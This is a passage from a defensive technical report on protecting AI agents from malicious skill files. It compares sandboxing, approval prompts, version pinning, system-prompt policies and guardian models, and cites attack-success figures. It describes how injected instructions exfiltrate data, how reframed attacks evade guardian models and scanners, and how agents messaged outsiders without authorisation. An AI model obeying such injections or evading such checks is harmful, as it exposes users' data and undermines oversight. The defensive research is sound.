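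Skills are a different setting from browsers, so the best evidence about them here is not a browser result but the earlier finding that attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked at least once in 44.7% of cases. To show that training had closed the gap, a laboratory would need to test a model on new malicious skills written by people who could study it and revise their attacks.

### Limiting what a skill can reach

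A model may fail to recognise an attack, so it also helps to limit the damage an attack can do. The principle of least privilege does this by giving a program only the access its job requires. Most agent programs instead let a skill use whatever the user has approved for the session. A skill's header can list the tools it needs, but Nesbitt notes in an analysis of skill registries that some agent programs enforce the list, some treat it as advice and some don't read it.

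A sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, can enforce the limit from outside. Expense-sheet, the hypothetical skill that turns receipts into a spreadsheet, needs one folder and no network access. In a sandbox with only that folder and no network, a malicious version could still falsify the totals or delete the receipts, but it couldn't read the browser's passwords or send data to an attacker, even if nobody had checked its script before it ran. Willison recommends running unattended coding agents in sandboxes, with restricted network access and no access to cloud credentials or keys for logging in to other computers.

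Limiting permissions affects some skills more than others. Expense-sheet loses nothing, but a skill that books flights needs network access and a way to pay. Someone also has to work out what each skill needs, and a user who finds this tedious may grant every permission.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about when taking away an agent's tools prevents leaks. In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email tells the model to open a web address that contains the account number, which would reveal the number to the attacker. If the agent program withdraws web access when the agent reads the email, the model can still try to open the address, but the attempt fails.

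Dongol defines an agent as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from a reference agent, which has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the calendar, that counts as harmless, because the attacker could have got it by asking for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes the agent send a password reset code, that counts as a leak.

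The main theorem says that an agent is secure in this sense if the agent program withdraws every tool an injection could use, no later than the first untrusted text, and never gives them back. The proof assumes that:

- each injected instruction causes a single tool call;
- the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on which calls the agent program refuses;
- the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

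The defence also depends on timing. If the agent loses its tools only after reading the email and then a secret, an injected tool call can run before the tools are removed.

This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to skills. Dongol's agents follow a plan that a trusted component fixes before reading anything untrusted, while an agent using a skill takes part of its plan from the skill. Schmotz and colleagues make the same objection to defences of this type in general. The mechanism can still help. An agent program could cut off network access whenever it opened a stranger's skill, provided the block also covered the skill's scripts. This would correctly stop the backup skill from working at the law firm, but it would also stop it at the engineering firm, where it should be allowed to work.

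A less drastic option is to allow only certain network destinations. This helps prevent theft but doesn't stop a malicious skill from deleting or encrypting files. It can also fail if the attacker can use an approved destination. In PromptArmor's test, described earlier, the stolen files left through an approved service on which the attacker had an account. A company can make the list much more restrictive for a single skill than for a general-purpose agent.

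### Asking before outward actions

Asking the user to confirm an action helps when the user can tell whether the action is proper but the agent can't. This works only if the user approves the exact action. Dongol describes an agent that needs the user's approval for each reply, but each approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can use up the approval to send private data, and the agent program then blocks the reply the user approved.

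If Alice approves the exact text and recipient, the agent can't send the private data in place of her reply. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data is identical to the reply. For most people that risk is negligible, and far smaller than the risk of approving "send email" in general.

Some evidence suggests that a clear rule about approval helps. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asks an agent to take an internal action, which the user has authorised, and to message an outsider, which the user hasn't authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had also said that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

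Nobody in those scenarios was trying to trick the agent, and the rule was only text that the model could ignore. It would be safer for the agent program to hold every outgoing message until the user approves it, but this takes up the user's attention. Nesbitt notes that people reflexively click through the dialog asking whether they trust a project, because it appears every time they open one. Confirmation is therefore best kept for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a file to a new address.

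### Fixed versions and curated collections

Pinning a skill to one version guards against an attacker who publishes a harmless skill and adds harmful content later. The user keeps the version that passed the check, and a scanner checks each new version before it replaces the old one. This delays updates, including those that fix security flaws.

Pinning a skill to a version often provides less protection than it seems to. According to Nesbitt, a skill's "version" usually means whatever is in the author's repository when the agent program fetches it. Even when a file records the installed version, it typically stores the name and number without a fingerprint of the contents, so someone who takes over the name can supply different files under the same number. Automatic updates usually install without prompting the user again, even if the new version requests a secret, such as a cloud password,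 that the old one didn't need.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the files change. Software package managers already use hashes for this. If the agent program also checked the hash each time it loaded a skill, it would detect when a skill had rewritten its own instructions, as in the *SkillHarm* attacks. It wouldn't detect a change to a web page that the skill's instructions direct the agent to read.

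Nesbitt also describes how some package managers wait 24 to 72 hours before giving users a new version, so that scanners and researchers have time to find an attack. This delay would have done little against TrojanPony, because a marketplace still listed its fake skills months after the campaign began.

Curated collections address the problem that anyone can publish a skill, but they take staff time and leave users with fewer skills. Nesbitt writes that a marketplace described as "curated" is often just a list of other people's repositories, whose curator has looked at the names and descriptions but never at the files. If the list points to a repository rather than a fixed copy, the author can change the skill after the curator has approved it.

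A marketplace can also restrict what a skill may contain. ClawHub distributes only certain file types, which exclude compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits thinks this greatly reduces the possible attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do. The firm used compiled code to get a skill past the scanners on skills.sh, which had no such rule, but had to find another method for ClawHub.

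### Security rules in the system prompt

A safeguard that takes fewer resources is to tell the agent what to look out for. In *SkillShield*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn known attacks into a security policy of up to 10,000 characters, which they put in the agent's system prompt. The policy is written in the format of a skill, but SkillShield doesn't check skills, and the attacks in the tests were harmful requests from the user.

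The researchers tested six models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-oss-120B. Without a defence, 67.4% of requests to run something harmful succeeded. A policy that covered every type of attack lowered this to 43.6%, about the same as with a separate safety classifier. A policy devoted to one type lowered it to 14.5% for that type, but a defender would have to know in advance which type to expect. The severity of the malware the agents wrote fell from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

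The policies caused few unnecessary refusals. On average, the agents declined 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds, though Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents completed the rest. Some attacks failed even though the agent didn't refuse. With one version of the general policy, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests, but most of its attempts to carry them out failed. This protection is fragile because a more capable model might succeed.

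*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, a June 2026 study from Patronus AI and NVIDIA, provides better evidence on skills, using 139 cases from Skill-Inject. Adding a general policy of 48 rules to the system prompt lowered the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36.0% to 26.6%. Even naming the exact attack in the prompt, which a real defender would never know, lowered the rate only to 23.0%.

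### A second model between the agent and the skill

The same study tested guardians, which are language models that filter a skill before the agent reads it. A static guardian rewrites the skill before the session starts to remove anything it flags as malicious. This is close to a check at installation, except that it tries to repair the skill instead of rejecting it. A dynamic guardian works during the session, passing on a cleaned version of each skill document the agent requests.

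The table gives the results as percentages. In each case, the guardian used the same model as the agent.

| Model | Attacks: no guardian | Attacks: static | Attacks: dynamic | Tasks done: no guardian | Tasks done: static | Tasks done: dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
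| Nemotron Super 120B | 12.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 |

Both guardians did far better than a warning in the system prompt, probably because the agent never saw most of the malicious instructions. Neither type was consistently better than the other.

The researchers then reframed the attacks, keeping the malicious instruction but changing how the skill presented it. They translated some skills into Spanish or Japanese and used an automated search to find three more ways to disguise the instruction. They again used Sonnet 4.5, testing it on 43 cases where the automated attacks had done well, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any version of the attack worked in at least two of three runs. The attacker succeeded in 35 cases (81.4%) without a guardian, 17 (39.5%) with the static guardian, and 8 (18.6%) with the dynamic one.

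These percentages come from cases chosen for their vulnerability, so they don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on skills in general. They are more useful for comparing the guardians. Each let through 9.3% of the 43 cases in their original wording, and the guardians differed only on the reframed attacks. This may be because the dynamic guardian often relayed a skill in several smaller pieces. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions with a single exchange between agent and guardian, and in 3% of those with three or more.

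The automated search developed its attacks against an agent with no guardian. An attacker who could practise against the guardian would probably do better.

The guardians also had drawbacks that the table doesn't show. The static one merged every skill's extra documents into SKILL.md, and the presentation skill lost about half its content. The dynamic one adds a delay whenever the agent reads a skill. On the 43 vulnerable cases with the original attacks, the agent completed 58.1% of tasks without a guardian, 51.2% with the static one and 39.5% with the dynamic one. The paper reports a much higher 95.3% for both guardians, apparently because it counts a task as done if the agent completed it under any version of the attack.

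The attacks were also context-dependent instructions, like the one about backups. A guardian that deletes the backup line protects the law firm but breaks the engineering firm's skill. The study didn't test whether guardians would keep a step that was authorised.

A second model can instead monitor the agent's actions, like the classifier in Claude Code's Auto Mode. This addresses harm that can't be detected by reading any text in advance. However, the classifier can allow harmful actions and block protective ones. In an August 2026 case that Willison describes, it let Claude start a malicious program, then blocked the command when Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program.

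### Why two checks miss more than multiplication suggests

Suppose a company has two screening models read every skill and blocks any skill that either one flags. Each model misses 10% of malicious skills. Together they would miss 1% (10% of 10%), or 10 out of 1,000 malicious skills, only if the skills that one model misses are no harder than average for the other.

Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 are crude and 100 are well disguised. Each model misses 2% of the crude skills and 82% of the disguised ones. That is 18 plus 82, so each still misses 100 skills, or 10%. But the number that both miss is

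$$900 \times 0.02^2 + 100 \times 0.82^2 \approx 0.4 + 67.2 = 67.6$$

About 68 malicious skills get through, nearly seven times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. In general, if a share $w_t$ of malicious skills is of type $t$, and the two checks miss shares $a_t$ and $b_t$ of that type, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_t w_t\,a_t\,b_t = m_A m_B + \operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the overall miss rates, and the covariance is positive when both checks tend to miss the same types. In the example it is 0.0576, which accounts for most of the 6.8%. The formula assumes that the checks' errors are independent within each type. If they aren't, the combined miss rate can be as high as 10%, and the second check then adds nothing.

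Different safeguards are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Trail of Bits got both its skill with hidden compiled code and its persuasive skill past Cisco's scanner and all three services on skills.sh. Using models from different companies may not prevent this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried the emails that had worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, on other models. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

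Attackers can increase the overlap by publishing only the kind of skill that gets through. If all 1,000 skills were well disguised, about 672 would pass both checks. The second model also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 3% of harmless skills and their errors are unrelated, the company will block 5.9% of harmless skills.

Adding a safeguard that fails for different reasons helps more than adding another similar one. A third screening model with the same weaknesses would reduce the 68 skills only to about 55. A network block that stopped just half of the attacks, however well disguised, would reduce them to 34, because what it blocks doesn't depend on the skill's explanation.
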